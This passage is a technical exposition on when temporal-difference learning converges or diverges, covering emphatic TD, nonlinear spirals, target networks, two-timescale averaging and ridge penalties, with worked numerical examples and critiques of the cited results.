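The common summary that any two ingredients are safe together holds for evaluating a fixed policy with linear features and suitable step sizes, but with a nonlinear approximator TD can diverge even on on-policy data. "Safe" also means only that the estimates converge, not that they are good, as the single-feature version of the three-state cycle showed. The full triad does not always cause divergence, since the two-state chain converges under equal sampling whenever γ is below 5/6.

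In policy evaluation, on-policy linear TD converges from any starting weights. Rawat (2026) is therefore too broad in listing "the absence of global convergence guarantees outside of tabular settings" among the weaknesses of reinforcement learning in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*.

### How far the data may stray

The chain and the star both give too little training to the states where the evaluated policy spends its time. Overmars and colleagues turn this into a test. For each state i, compare its training share d(i) with its inflow, Σⱼ d(j)P(j, i). The inflow is the share of moves that would end in i if the agent started from the training data and followed the evaluated policy for one step. With linearly independent features, TD converges if

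γ(d(i) + inflow(i)) < 2d(i)

for every state. On-policy, the inflow equals the training share and the condition reduces to γ < 1. The proof adds A to its transpose, as Sutton's did, and checks that each diagonal entry of the inner matrix outweighs the rest of its row.

The test is sufficient but far from necessary. In the two-state chain with ε = 0 and equal sampling, s₂ has a share of ½ and an inflow of 1, so the test guarantees convergence only for γ below 2/3. The true threshold is 5/6. Little of this gap arises because the test must hold for every choice of features, since the exact threshold for the worst possible features on this chain is 0.83. In the star, the centre has an inflow of seven times its share, so the test guarantees convergence only for γ below 0.25, although divergence does not begin until 0.88.

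Applying the test requires the training shares, which may be unknown. For reversible chains, Overmars and colleagues derive a condition that uses only transition probabilities. They take the ratio P(i, j)/P(j, i) between the probability of each move and that of its reverse. Let c be the largest factor by which this ratio differs between the evaluated policy and the policy that collects the data. TD converges with probability one if

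γ < 2/(c + 1).

Identical ratios give c = 1 and allow any discount below 1. c must stay below 1.22 at γ = 0.9 and below 1.02 at γ = 0.99. For a random walk on a graph with weighted edges, c is at most δ² if the two policies' edge weights differ by at most a factor of δ. A discount of 0.99 therefore allows the edge weights to differ by only about 1%.

The theorem requires the data-collecting chain to be reversible. The evaluated chain doesn't have to be reversible, but whenever it can move from one state to another, it must also be able to move back, and both chains must allow the same moves. The two-state chain falls outside the theorem because the evaluated policy never returns from s₂ to s₁. In numerical experiments on simple random walks, Overmars and colleagues found a significant gap between their bounds and the discounts at which the condition behind their proof fails. A discount that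 violates the bound is therefore not evidence that a run will diverge.

### Reweighting the updates

Instead of restricting the data, a learner can change how much each update counts. Sutton and colleagues proposed emphatic TD, which multiplies each update by a running quantity called the followon trace,

Fₜ = 1 + γρₜ₋₁Fₜ₋₁, starting from F₀ = 1.

The trace grows while the agent takes actions that the evaluated policy favours, and it falls back to 1 after an action that the evaluated policy never takes. On average, this gives each state the weight

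f = d + γPᵀd + (γPᵀ)²d + …,

the discounted number of visits it would receive if the evaluated policy took over from the training data. In the two-state chain with ε = 0, s₁ can occur only as a starting state, so its weight is 0.5. The weight of s₂ is 0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … = 9.5. These weights change A from −0.2 to 3.4, so the average update now moves toward the correct answer.

Emphatic TD stabilizes the average update for any linearly independent features and any discount below 1. By the definition of f, the discounted inflow into state i under the new weights is f(i) − d(i), which is always less than f(i), so the inflow test always holds. But the average update is still not the gradient of any loss. In the star, the update to w₁ depends on w₇ while the update to w₇ does not depend on w₁, so A remains asymmetric. Other methods replace the TD update with descent on a true loss.

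A stable average update does not by itself guarantee that learning from single transitions converges. *On Convergence of Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (2015) proved this convergence for linear features. *Emphatic Temporal-Difference Learning* (Mahmood, Yu and colleagues, 2015) brings together the stability and convergence results and shows how a user can direct the approximator's limited capacity toward chosen states.

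The followon trace can be extremely noisy. Sutton and colleagues expected it to have much less variance than an earlier method that multiplied all the importance sampling ratios since the start of training, because discounting shrinks old ratios. For the coin-tossing agent, ρ² averages 2, so the average square of the trace grows by a factor of about 0.81 × 2 = 1.62 per step. In the long run the trace has a mean of 10 and an infinite variance. After a left move and then ten right moves in a row, it reaches 802. If the next move is also to the right, a step size of 0.1 turns a weight of 10 into about −632. In the star the corresponding growth factor is 6.9. Convergence proofs handle such jumps by having the step size shrink over time, but steps small enough to control the jumps can make learning very slow.

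Ghiassian, Rafiee and Sutton (2017), in *A First Empirical Study of Emphatic Temporal Difference Learning*, compared emphatic TD with TD(0) on Mountain Car, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill. Both methods settled on-policy and off-policy, although TD(0) had no off-policy guarantee. Emphatic TD settled at the lower error, but TD(0)'s error temporarily fell below that level before rising to its final value. Emphatic TD also learned significantly more slowly on off-policy data, so stopping a run early could favour TD(0).

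## A three-state chain with a nonlinear approximator: divergence on on-policy data

With on-policy data, TD converges when the approximator is linear but can diverge when it is nonlinear. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed this with a chain of three states and a single weight. At each step the agent stays where it is with probability ½ and otherwise moves on in the order 1 → 3 → 2 → 1. The rows of the transition matrix P are therefore (½, 0, ½), (½, ½, 0) and (0, ½, ½). All rewards are 0, so all true values are 0. The agent spends a third of its time in each state, so each state gets a third of the training.

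The approximator turns the weight θ into three estimates:

V₁(θ) = 10e^(εθ) cos(ωθ)

V₂(θ) = 10e^(εθ) cos(ωθ − 2π/3)

V₃(θ) = 10e^(εθ) cos(ωθ + 2π/3)

Here ω is √3/2 and ε is a small positive number. The three estimates always add up to 0, so the points (V₁, V₂, V₃) lie in a plane, where they trace a spiral around the true values, (0, 0, 0). With ε = 0.05, their distance from the origin grows by 44% with each full turn as θ increases. Lowering θ brings them closer, so the approximator can get arbitrarily close to the true values.

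Suppose γ is 0.9 and θ starts at 0. The estimates are (10, −5, −5) and the targets γPV are (2.25, 2.25, −4.5). The targets are 0.45 times as far from the correct answer as the estimates are, which is consistent with the on-policy contraction. They are also rotated 60° from the estimates in the plane, in the direction the spiral turns as θ increases. A table would converge because it can change each estimate separately. Changing the single weight θ can only move the estimates along the spiral, so the updates that bring them closer to the targets also move them further from the correct answer.

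The TD errors in the three states are (−7.75, 7.25, 0.5), and the slopes of the estimates are (0.5, 7.25, −7.75). The average product of error and slope is 14.9, so θ rises. At the new weight, the errors and slopes are the same except for a rotation and a stretch, so θ rises again. The spiral passes closer to the original targets two turns further in, but θ would have to fall to get there, and the estimates would first move away from the targets.

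With a step size of 0.01, the estimates double after about 50 average updates and double again after about 13 more. The divergence speeds up because the slopes grow along with the errors, whereas in the linear two-state chain every doubling took the same number of updates.

Because there is only one weight, the update has an antiderivative. The expected update is g(θ) = 14.9e^(0.1θ), so the loss surface is

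L(θ) = −149e^(0.1θ).

This function decreases without bound as θ increases. As θ decreases, the function approaches 0 and the estimates approach their correct values. It has no minimum, and since g is never 0, TD has no fixed point either.

Whether TD raises or lowers θ depends on how tightly the curve winds. If ε exceeds 0.435, the curve's outward component pushes θ down more than its rotational component pushes it up, so TD lowers θ until the estimates approach 0. The approximator is infinitely differentiable, so kinks do not cause the divergence. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy nevertheless called it "somewhat contrived" and left open whether a standard neural network could behave the same way.

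### What curvature adds

For linear features, the matrix of derivatives of the expected update is −A, and on-policy data make A positive definite. A nonlinear approximator adds a second term, which Fellows, Smith and Whiteson (2023), in *Why Target Networks Stabilise Temporal Difference Methods*, use to explain why the on-policy guarantee fails:

∂g/∂θ = E[∇V(s)(γ∇V(s′) − ∇V(s))ᵀ] + E[δ∇²V(s)].

The first term is −A again, with the slopes ∇V(s) in place of fixed features. The second term multiplies the TD error δ by the curvature ∇²V(s), which measures how the slopes change with the weights. The second term is 0 for linear estimates because they have no curvature.

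On-policy sampling keeps the first term from pushing the weights away, by the same argument from the stationary distribution, but it does not control the curvature term. Fellows and colleagues point out that the curvature term can be arbitrarily large in the harmful direction, depending on the problem and the approximator. On the spiral at θ = 0, the first term is −29.2 and the curvature term is +30.7, for a total of +1.5. If the total stayed below some fixed negative number at every θ, g would have to fall through 0 at some θ, and the weight would settle there.

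The curvature term is 0 wherever the expected TD error is 0 in every state. If a network can represent the true values exactly, on-policy training is therefore stable near the weights that do so, provided that every small change in the weights changes at least one value estimate. The spiral does not match the true values at any finite weight. A network's curvature term can also be large early in training, when its errors are large, or permanently, if it cannot fit the values.

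### Approximators and chains that rule out the spiral

Fellows and colleagues write that on-policy convergence cannot be proved for nonlinear approximators such as neural networks. This is true in general, but several narrower classes do have guarantees. In *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019) found that the spiral can be ruled out by restricting either the approximator alone or both the approximator and the chain. They study average updates in the limit of very small steps, so their analysis leaves out the effects of sampling noise and step size.

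The first restriction is homogeneity. An approximator is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by a positive number c multiplies every estimate by c^h, for some fixed h. Linear functions are homogeneous with h = 1. Networks without bias terms are also homogeneous if they use the ReLU activation, which passes positive inputs through and replaces negative ones with 0. Shrinking all the weights of such a network by the same factor moves its estimates straight toward 0. The estimates on the spiral can't move this way, because a small change in θ moves them at an angle of 87° to the line from the origin.

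This implies that the update shortens the weight vector whenever the norm of the estimates exceeds B = ‖R‖/(1 − γ), where R lists the expected rewards and the norm is the one from the on-policy linear proof. Brandfonbrener and Bruna conclude that the norm of the estimates must repeatedly fall below B + ε, for every ε > 0. This guarantee is weak. B is also the best general bound on the norm of the true values, so a network that always outputs 0 does about as well. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the estimates stay within the bound between these times. A second result does, but it assumes that large weights always produce large estimates. An ordinary ReLU network violates that assumption, because setting its output weights to 0 makes every estimate 0, however large the other weights are.

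Adding a linear part to the network improves the baseline from the zero function to the best linear fit. The estimates then return to within 2/(1 − γ) times the error of that fit. Brandfonbrener and Bruna describe this bound as similar to the one for linear TD, but they compare it with the looser of the two linear bounds. At γ = 0.9, their factor is 20, while the factor in the sharper linear bound is 2.3.

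The second route gives convergence to the true values and builds on Ollivier's theorem that TD descends a true loss on reversible chains. Brandfonbrener and Bruna show that a chain may depart from reversibility if the approximator is well conditioned, meaning that it can move the estimates about equally easily in every direction. They measure conditioning by the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of ∇V∇Vᵀ, where ∇V has one row of slopes per state. TD converges from any starting weights if this ratio stays below the chain's reversibility coefficient,

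min over x of (‖Sx‖² + ‖Āx‖²) / ‖Kx‖².

Here Ā = D(I − γP) is the matrix A in the tabular case, S is its symmetric part, and K is its antisymmetric part, which produces the rotation. The coefficient is infinite for a reversible chain and 8.9 for the spiral's chain at γ = 0.9. The spiral fails the test because its single weight can move the three estimates in only one direction, which makes the ratio infinite. A finite ratio requires at least as many weights as states, which rules out most practical agents.

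Brandfonbrener and Bruna also made the spiral converge, although their theorem does not cover it. In one set of runs, they let the agent move in reverse with a probability δ of up to 0.23, and enough reverse movement stopped the divergence. In the version above, subtracting δ from the probability of a forward move reverses the direction of the update at δ = 0.22, just before the chain becomes fully reversible at 0.25.

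The other runs used the same chain but bootstrapped after k steps instead of one, and k = 3 was enough to prevent divergence. Each further step multiplies the target by 0.45 and rotates it another 60°. After two steps, the target is still ahead on the spiral and so increases θ. After three, it is on the opposite side of the origin, so it pulls the estimates inward without rotating them in either direction.

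Brandfonbrener and Bruna prove that whenever Ā has a non-real eigenvalue, some approximator makes on-policy TD diverge from every starting weight. The three-state cycle on which TD converged with a table has a pair of such eigenvalues, and a suitable spiral makes TD diverge there too. So a convergence theorem that covers non-reversible chains of this kind has to assume something about the approximator.

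### Very wide networks that barely move

One such assumption is that the network is very wide. With suitable scaling, small changes to each weight can then change the output a lot, so the slopes ∇V(s) stay close to their initial values and the curvature term becomes small. In this setting, called the lazy regime, the network behaves like a linear approximator whose features are its initial slopes, and the on-policy linear theorem applies approximately.

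Two groups developed this idea for TD in 2019. Agazzi and Lu proved that the average dynamics converge in the lazy regime, without assuming a reversible chain. According to Brandfonbrener and Bruna, *Neural Temporal-Difference Learning Converges to Global Optima*, by Cai and colleagues, studies networks with one hidden layer in which only the first layer is trained. It derives global convergence in the limit of large width, under a regularity assumption on the stationary distribution.

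These proofs rely on the network not learning features. The random initial weights fix its features, and training only reweights them. A linear approximator with random features would behave nearly the same way, so the results provide little evidence about networks whose hidden units change substantially during training.

### Relaxation against a moving target

A mean-field analysis allows the hidden units' weights to change during training. It describes a wide network by the distribution of these weights rather than by each weight. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, use such a description to prove that TD converges while the features change. Earlier mean-field work on TD had not proved this. By their account, Zhang and colleagues (2020) guaranteed only that the estimates are good at some point during training. Agazzi and Lu (2022) showed that if the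 process converges, it converges to the true values, but they proved convergence only in the lazy regime.

The network averages the outputs of many units,

V(s) = average of σ₁(c)σ₂(wᵀs + b),

where each unit has its own weights c, w and b, and the activations σ₁ and σ₂ are smooth and bounded. With infinitely many units, a distribution ν over the weights replaces the list of units. The frozen-target loss from earlier then becomes H(μ, ν), in which the distribution μ produces the targets and ν produces the estimates. Because the estimates are averages over ν, this loss is convex in ν, even though it is not convex in the weights of a single unit.

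Settai and colleagues change the TD update in two ways. They add a quadratic penalty of strength λ, which pulls every unit's weights toward 0, and they add random noise of strength τ to every step, which spreads the units out. For fixed targets, the units then settle into the distribution that minimizes

F(μ, ν) = H(μ, ν) + (λ/2)E‖weights‖² − τ · entropy(ν).

This minimizer is unique. Write T(μ) for it, so that applying T is one round of fitted iteration with the penalty and noise included. In actual TD the targets come from the current distribution ν_t, so the minimizer T(ν_t) moves while the units approach it. The proof follows the gap

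G(t) = F(ν_t, ν_t) − F(ν_t, T(ν_t)),

which is how much further the loss would fall if the targets froze at time t and training continued to the end.

Two rates decide whether the gap closes. The first is ρτ, the rate at which the units relax toward the minimizer when the targets stand still. The constant ρ comes from a log-Sobolev inequality, a standard condition that guarantees exponential relaxation of noisy descent. The second is L_p, which measures how strongly a change in the targets alters the loss that the units are descending. Settai and colleagues show that

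dG/dt ≤ −2(ρτ − L_p)G.

If ρτ exceeds L_p, relaxation outpaces the moving target and the gap shrinks at least as fast as e^(−2(ρτ − L_p)t). Asadi and colleagues made a similar comparison between optimization force and target force, but their convergence theorem did not cover ordinary neural networks.

A closing gap shows only that the units are approaching the current minimizer, which could keep moving. Changing the targets from μ₁ to μ₂ moves the minimizer by at most L_p/(ρτ) times the distance between μ₁ and μ₂. When L_p/(ρτ) is below 1, the map T from targets to minimizer is a contraction and has exactly one fixed point ν*. The distance from ν_t to ν* then shrinks in proportion to e^(−(ρτ − L_p)t), so the final distribution converges, not just an average over training or the best distribution reached along the way.

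Computing the Lyapunov function G requires T(ν_t) but not ν*. Obtaining T(ν_t) means freezing the targets and training a copy of the network until it converges.

The theorem concerns the modified dynamics, and their fixed point is generally not the true value function. For on-policy data, and if some distribution ν^π represents the true values exactly, the error at the fixed point is at most

√(τ · KL(ν^π ‖ N) / (1 − γ)),

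where N is the normal distribution to which the penalty and noise alone would lead, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The bias is small if a distribution close to N can already represent the values. If no distribution represents them exactly, a further term appears, which multiplies the error of the best representation by (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), or 199 at γ = 0.99.

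Convergence does not require on-policy data, and Settai and colleagues extend the result to soft Q-learning, which replaces the largest Q-value in the target with a smooth approximation, β log Σ exp(Q/β). The same argument gives exponential convergence when ρτ exceeds a corresponding constant that does not depend on β. However, the data must come from one fixed distribution, and a learning agent's data usually changes as its policy changes. The error bound also contains the factor 1/√d_min, where d_min is the rarest state–action pair's share of the data. With 10,000 equally common pairs, this factor is 100, and it is multiplied by 1/(1 − γ).

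The condition ρτ > L_p is very hard to meet. Settai and colleagues illustrate their theory on Asterix and Breakout from MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games, with γ = 0.99 and 4,096 units. Each unit outputs 100 tanh(c) tanh(wᵀs + b). The factor of 100 lets the estimates reach the largest possible value for rewards of up to 1 per step, but it is squared in L_p, so L_p is at least 0.99 × 100² = 9,900. The relaxation rate ρτ cannot exceed λ, because far from 0 the penalty is the only substantial force on the weights. The theorem therefore requires λ above 9,900, but the experiments used 0.1. At the noise level of these experiments, setting λ to 10,000 would hold the estimates near 0 in a task with a constant reward of 1, where the true value is 100.

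A smaller discount factor γ relaxes the requirement. For bounded units that can represent values up to 1/(1 − γ), L_p is at least γ/(1 − γ)², which is 90 at γ = 0.9. The analysis also assumes infinitely many units, continuous time and exact average updates. Settai and colleagues leave finite networks, finite steps and sampled data to future work.

They acknowledge that their MinAtar runs do not test the condition, since they did not estimate ρ or L_p. The runs evaluated fixed, pretrained policies. On Asterix, the squared TD error of the unmodified method fell and then rose, and the penalty suppressed the rise. On Breakout, the unmodified method was already stable and the penalty helped less. Adding noise to the penalty made only a modest difference in either game. A penalty can also lower the squared TD error by flattening the estimates, without bringing them closer to the true values.

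## Freezing the target: when a target network helps, does nothing or does harm

TD can diverge when an update moves the targets further than it moves the estimates toward them. A target network slows the targets down by computing them from θ, a delayed copy of the weights w. There are two common schedules for renewing θ. In hard copying, the learner takes k gradient steps on w and then sets θ equal to w. In slow averaging, also called Polyak averaging, the learner moves θ a small fraction β of the way toward w after every step:

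θ ← θ + β(w − θ).

Lee and He give deep Q-learning as an example of hard copying, and deep deterministic policy gradient, an actor–critic method, as an example of slow averaging. Hard copying is ordinary TD when k = 1 and approaches fitted iteration as k grows.

### One equation, different preconditioners

For linear features, a whole round of hard copying reduces to a single update of θ. While θ stays fixed, the average step on w is

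w ← w + α(b + M_θ θ − M_w w),

where M_w and M_θ are the matrices that measured the optimization force and the target force. This is ordinary regression, and its minimizer is w*(θ) = M_w⁻¹(b + M_θ θ). Each step multiplies the distance between w and w*(θ) by I − αM_w. A round starts with w = θ, and the initial distance θ − w*(θ) equals M_w⁻¹(Aθ − b), because A = M_w − M_θ. After k steps and the copy, the net effect is

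θ ← θ + C_k(b − Aθ), with C_k = α[I + (I − αM_w) + … + (I − αM_w)^(k−1)].

Wu and colleagues use this form to show that TD, target networks and fitted iteration all solve the same linear system, Aθ = b. They differ only in the preconditioner C_k, a matrix that multiplies the remaining error b − Aθ and changes the solver's path but not the solution. For TD the preconditioner is αI, which scales the error equally in every direction. For fitted iteration it is M_w⁻¹, which adapts to the features and the data. As k increases, C_k moves from αI to M_w⁻¹.

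Except at a few special step sizes, C_k is invertible, so an update of zero still requires Aθ = b. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, concludes that target networks can stabilize the updates but do not change the fixed point. Where the TD fixed point is a poor estimate, as in the single-feature version of the three-state cycle, a target network leads to the same poor estimate. Randomness in the next state does not change the fixed point either. Kang shows that it adds a variance term to the frozen-target loss, but this term depends only on θ, so the same w minimizes the loss.

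With full fitting, each round multiplies the error θ − θ* by the matrix F = M_w⁻¹M_θ. With k steps, the factor is

(I − αM_w)^k + [I − (I − αM_w)^k]F.

Wu and colleagues show that TD can converge when fitted iteration does not, and vice versa, even with linearly independent features and even though hard copying leads from TD to fitted iteration as k grows. When Aθ = b has exactly one solution, they prove that fitted iteration converges exactly when hard copying does for every sufficiently large k, at any step size for which the inner regression is stable. They also prove that if TD converges for small steps, so does hard copying with any fixed k, but the largest permitted step can shrink towards zero as k grows.

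On-policy linear TD doesn't need a target network to be stable. If the features are linearly independent and α is less than 1 divided by the largest eigenvalue of M_w, every eigenvalue of a round has the form (1 − σ) + σf, where 0 < σ ≤ 1 and |f| ≤ γ. Its size is therefore below 1 for every k. The bound on f comes from the same on-policy contraction that makes linear TD converge. With off-policy data, that bound is not guaranteed, and the effect of freezing depends on the problem.

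### Baird's star: freezing the target helps

Fellows and colleagues ran hard copying on Baird's star with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01. The estimates diverged at k = 1, diverged more slowly at k = 5 and 10, and converged when k was 500 or more.

Because the star's weights can represent any value function, full fitting sets every estimate exactly to its target. All seven targets are 0.99 times the old estimate at the centre, so the estimates are equal after one round and shrink by 1% in each later round. This is exact dynamic programming, which replaces every value in a table with its Bellman target.

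Under TD, updates at the outer states keep raising every target through the shared weight w₈. When the targets are frozen, the centre's estimate still rises at first but its target doesn't, so the error there grows until updates at the centre pull the estimate back down. Wu and colleagues prove that a target network is unnecessary for TD if the feature vectors of different states are orthogonal, so that training one state leaves the estimates for the others unchanged. The star's feature vectors are not orthogonal, because they all use w₈.

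With the average updates, the estimates switch from diverging to converging at k = 77. At k = 10 they eventually double about every 370 gradient steps, compared with 290 for TD, which is consistent with the slower divergence in the experiment. When k is already well above 77, freezing the target for longer wastes steps. At k = 120 the estimates eventually halve about every 2,000 steps, but at k = 500 they take about 30,000, because a round that fits its targets almost perfectly still removes only about 1% of the error.

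The threshold for k depends on the step size α, because the regression's progress before the next copy depends roughly on the product kα. With α = 0.001 the threshold rises to about 765, so k = 500 diverges, although it converged with α = 0.01.

This dependence explains why, as Fellows and colleagues prove, hard copying with a fixed k does not improve convergence if the step sizes decay to zero. As α shrinks, C_k approaches kαI, and k small steps toward a frozen target approximate one TD step of size kα. The benefit on the star depends entirely on step sizes that do not vanish. Fellows and colleagues recommend running with a fixed step size until progress stops, then reducing it, while keeping k as small as possible. On the star, that schedule would bring the divergence back unless k rose as α fell.

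### The two-state chain: no copying interval works

In the two-state chain with features 1 and 2, equal sampling and γ = 0.9, M_w is 2.5 and M_θ is 2.7, so full fitting multiplies the weight by 2.7/2.5 = 1.08 per round. If θ is 10, both targets are 18. The weight that best fits them is 10.8, which gives estimates of 10.8 and 21.6. The next targets are both 19.44, so the weight rises again.

For a step size of 0.1, k steps multiply the weight by

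1.08 − 0.08 × 0.75^k.

Each target update multiplies the weight by 1.02 under TD, and this factor rises toward 1.08 as k grows. It exceeds 1 for every k and at any step size that keeps the inner regression stable. The target network only spreads the growth over more gradient steps. The weight doubles every 35 steps under TD, about every 95 steps at k = 10 and about every 900 steps at k = 100, so a short run with a large k could look stable.

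On both the star and the chain, the features can represent the true values exactly. The star's features can also fit every intermediate set of targets. On the chain, the two states have equal targets, but the features fix their estimates in the ratio 1 to 2. Each regression therefore fits the targets only approximately and overshoots at s₂, the state whose estimate supplies the next targets.

Kang writes that target stabilization does not fix linear learning from off-policy data when that learning fails because the projected Bellman update does not contract. This is true of the chain, but it would be too strong as a rule about all off-policy data, because the star's data are also off-policy and a target network makes learning converge there.

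### Features of opposite sign: freezing the target does harm

Now suppose state s₁ has feature 1 and leads to s₂, which has feature −3 and ends the episode. All rewards are 0, γ is 0.9, and all training is on s₁. The correct weight is 0. When the estimate at s₁ is θ, its target is 0.9 × (−3θ) = −2.7θ.

TD converges on this problem for any step size below 0.54. With θ = 10 and a step size of 0.1, the target is −27, so one step moves the weight a tenth of the way there, from 10 to 6.3. This moves the target to about −17. Each step multiplies the weight by 0.63. Full fitting instead moves the weight to −27, then to 72.9, and the weight keeps growing in size and alternating in sign.

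Hard copying lies in between. With a step size of 0.1, a round multiplies the weight by

−2.7 + 3.7 × 0.9^k.

| Steps per copy, k | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | Full fitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factor per round | 0.63 | −0.003 | −0.52 | −0.93 | −1.11 | −2.7 |

At k = 3 the copy happens to occur just as the weight passes through the correct answer, so one round almost solves the problem. Learning converges for k up to 7 and diverges at k = 8. Halving the step size to 0.05 raises the limit on k to 15, as the theorem on small steps by Wu and colleagues suggests. A large kα causes divergence here, whereas the star needs a large kα.

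Full fitting still diverges when s₂ receives some training, with a target of 0 because the episode ends there, as long as s₂'s share of the training stays below about 16%. On-policy training would give s₂ half, and the factor per round would then be −0.27.

Wu and colleagues also warn that more steps per target can cause divergence when the features are linearly dependent, because part of the preconditioner C_k grows with k in directions orthogonal to every feature vector. But this part has no effect on the average update, because b − Aθ is a combination of the trained states' feature vectors and so has no component in those directions. The example above shows that larger k can do harm for another reason, even with a single feature.

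### Slow averaging and two timescales

Slow averaging moves the target network's weights gradually toward the fitted weights instead of setting them equal in one step. Researchers usually study it with two-timescale analysis, which Vivek Borkar introduced in 1997 for pairs of coupled updates with different speeds. Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021) apply this analysis to target networks in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*.

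Both step sizes shrink over time, but β shrinks faster than α, so that β/α tends to zero. From the viewpoint of the fast weights w, the target weights θ then hardly move, and w settles at the regression solution w*(θ). From the viewpoint of θ, the fast weights have always settled already. The motion of θ therefore follows the differential equation

dθ/dt = w*(θ) − θ = (F − I)(θ − θ*).

As Chen and Maguluri explain, noisy updates with suitably shrinking steps converge almost surely, under mild conditions, if the corresponding differential equation settles at its resting point from every start. For this equation, that happens exactly when every eigenvalue of F has a real part below 1. Full fitting with hard copies has a stricter requirement, that every eigenvalue's modulus (its distance from zero in the complex plane) be below 1. An eigenvalue of −2.7 meets the condition for slow averaging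 but not the one for hard copying, while an eigenvalue of 1.08 meets neither.

| Problem | Eigenvalues of F | TD with small steps | Hard copying with large k | Slow averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baird's star | 0.99 and 0 | diverges | converges | converges |
| Two-state chain | 1.08 | diverges | diverges | diverges |
| Features 1 and −3 | −2.7 | converges | diverges | converges |

On the problem with features of opposite sign, the fitted solution lies on the opposite side of zero from the target. Once w has settled, each step multiplies the target by 1 − 3.7β. This factor stays between −1 and 1 for any β below 0.54, so the target shrinks toward zero, the correct answer. On the chain, the fitted solution lies on the same side as the target but further from zero, so even a very small β moves the target away from the correct answer.

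With one weight, slow averaging and small-step TD either both converge or both fail to, because M_w is a positive number and A = M_w(1 − F) is positive exactly when F is below 1. With several weights, M_w is a matrix that can change an update's direction as well as its length, so either method can converge where the other diverges. In the star example, TD diverges and slow averaging converges.

The two speeds need not be far apart in practice. For the average updates on the star, with small steps, slow averaging converges whenever β is less than about twice α. At α = 0.01, β can be anything below about 0.02, the value at which the target lags the weights by about 50 steps. The theorems assume an ever-growing separation so that w can be treated as settled, but a particular problem may converge without it.

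### What the guarantees cost

Lee and He proved convergence for several kinds of target network, but only for linear features and on-policy data, where plain TD converges too. Their version of slow averaging moves θ at a fixed multiple δ of the fast step size and converges with probability one for any positive δ, so the ratio between the two speeds doesn't have to grow. In another variant, each of two sets of weights is used to compute targets for the other, and an extra term pulls them together. If the two sets start equal and use the same samples, they stay equal, and the method reduces to TD with a different step-size rule.

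Lee and He's error bound for hard copying has two terms: the starting error, which shrinks by a factor of γ each round, and the error added each round because the regression stops early. If every regression ends within a mean squared distance ε of its solution, the accumulated error is at most proportional to √ε/(1 − γ), so an imprecise fit does more harm when γ is close to 1. Reaching an error of δ in the value weights takes on the order of (1/δ²) ln(1/δ) samples. This matches a known bound for TD except for the logarithm, so the analysis doesn't show that a target network speeds up on-policy learning.

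Lee and He's simulations were more favourable. On a ten-state chain, slow averaging was slower than TD at first but later had lower error and less variance. They chose the settings by trial and error, and hard copying sometimes fluctuated until they reduced the step size from round to round. This is modest evidence, from a problem where every state leads to every state with equal probability.

Fellows and colleagues give a convergence guarantee for off-policy data, nonlinear approximators and fixed step sizes. They assume that full fitting is a contraction and that the frozen-target loss curves upward in every direction. With a large enough k, hard copying then converges to within a distance of the fixed point that depends on the step size and the sampling noise. The required k can be modest. If full fitting multiplies errors by at most 0.85, a single TD step by at most 1.5, and each gradient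 step closes at least a tenth of the gap in every direction, their formula gives k = 28.

These assumptions exclude the chain and the problem with features of opposite sign, as they should. But they also exclude the star, so the theorem doesn't cover the star experiment it accompanies. The star has more weights than states, which makes the loss flat in one direction. Also, although the largest eigenvalue of F is 0.99, a single round can multiply an error in the weights by up to 1.74. The theorem limits this growth in every round, while convergence only requires the errors to shrink eventually.

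Fellows and colleagues also claim that a suitable penalty can always make full fitting contract without moving the TD fixed points, for any decision problem, data or approximator. Their penalties vanish when w equals θ, so they leave the TD update and its matrix A unchanged. No such penalty can work on the two-state chain, where A is −0.2. If the penalized loss has curvature h, full fitting multiplies the weight by 1 + 0.2/h, which exceeds 1 for any positive h. A negative h can bring the factor below 1, but then the frozen-target loss has no minimum. The claim that tuning k and α can break the deadly triad on every problem is therefore too strong.

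Zhang and colleagues accept a change of destination. They add a ridge penalty of strength η, which pulls w toward 0 at every step, and prove that slow averaging then converges for linear features and off-policy data. The limit solves

(A + ηI)w = b

instead of Aw = b. The proof also needs two projections, which pull θ and w back whenever they leave a large ball around the origin. The projection on w limits how fast θ can move, so the fast weights can keep up. The ball for w is slightly smaller than the one for θ, which keeps θ from pressing against its own boundary forever. With large balls the projections rarely act, so the penalty is the main price.

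The penalty causes a large error on the two-state chain. Let the reward be −0.8 on leaving s₁ and 0.2 on each step at s₂. The true values are then 1 and 2, and the weight θ = 1 represents them exactly. The penalized solution is −0.2/(η − 0.2). Stability requires η above 0.2, and every such η gives a weight with the wrong sign, such as −2 at η = 0.3 and about −0.1 at η = 2.1. The theorem's condition, carried over to state values, requires η above about 2, which keeps the estimates stable by shrinking them close to zero.

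The penalty can also improve the answer. Zhang and colleagues examined a two-state example due to Kolter in which the features nearly fit the true values, but the TD fixed point's error grows without bound as one state's share of the training approaches about 0.71. A penalty of 0.01 did not remove this spike, but penalties of 0.02 and 0.03 kept the error bounded. Near that share, A is almost singular, and a small penalty prevents division by almost zero. On the chain with equal sampling, the penalty has to reverse the sign of A, which is a much larger change.

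Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a strong enough ridge penalty would stabilize TD without a target network when the policy being evaluated is fixed. The target network matters more in their result for Q-learning, because the target contains the largest Q-value, which makes it unclear whether any penalty alone would be enough. With the target frozen, the update of w is again a regression, and its stability no longer depends on that maximum. The result allows the data-collecting policy to change with the estimates, but it requires small features, and the larger the projection balls, the smaller the features must be.

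Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on the star with constant step sizes and no projections. Slow averaging converged even with no penalty (η = 0), while the standard methods diverged even with a mild one. Zhang and colleagues leave open when the penalty can be dropped. For policy evaluation with linear features, constant data and well-separated speeds, that depends on the eigenvalues of F. The star needs no penalty because its largest eigenvalue is 0.99.

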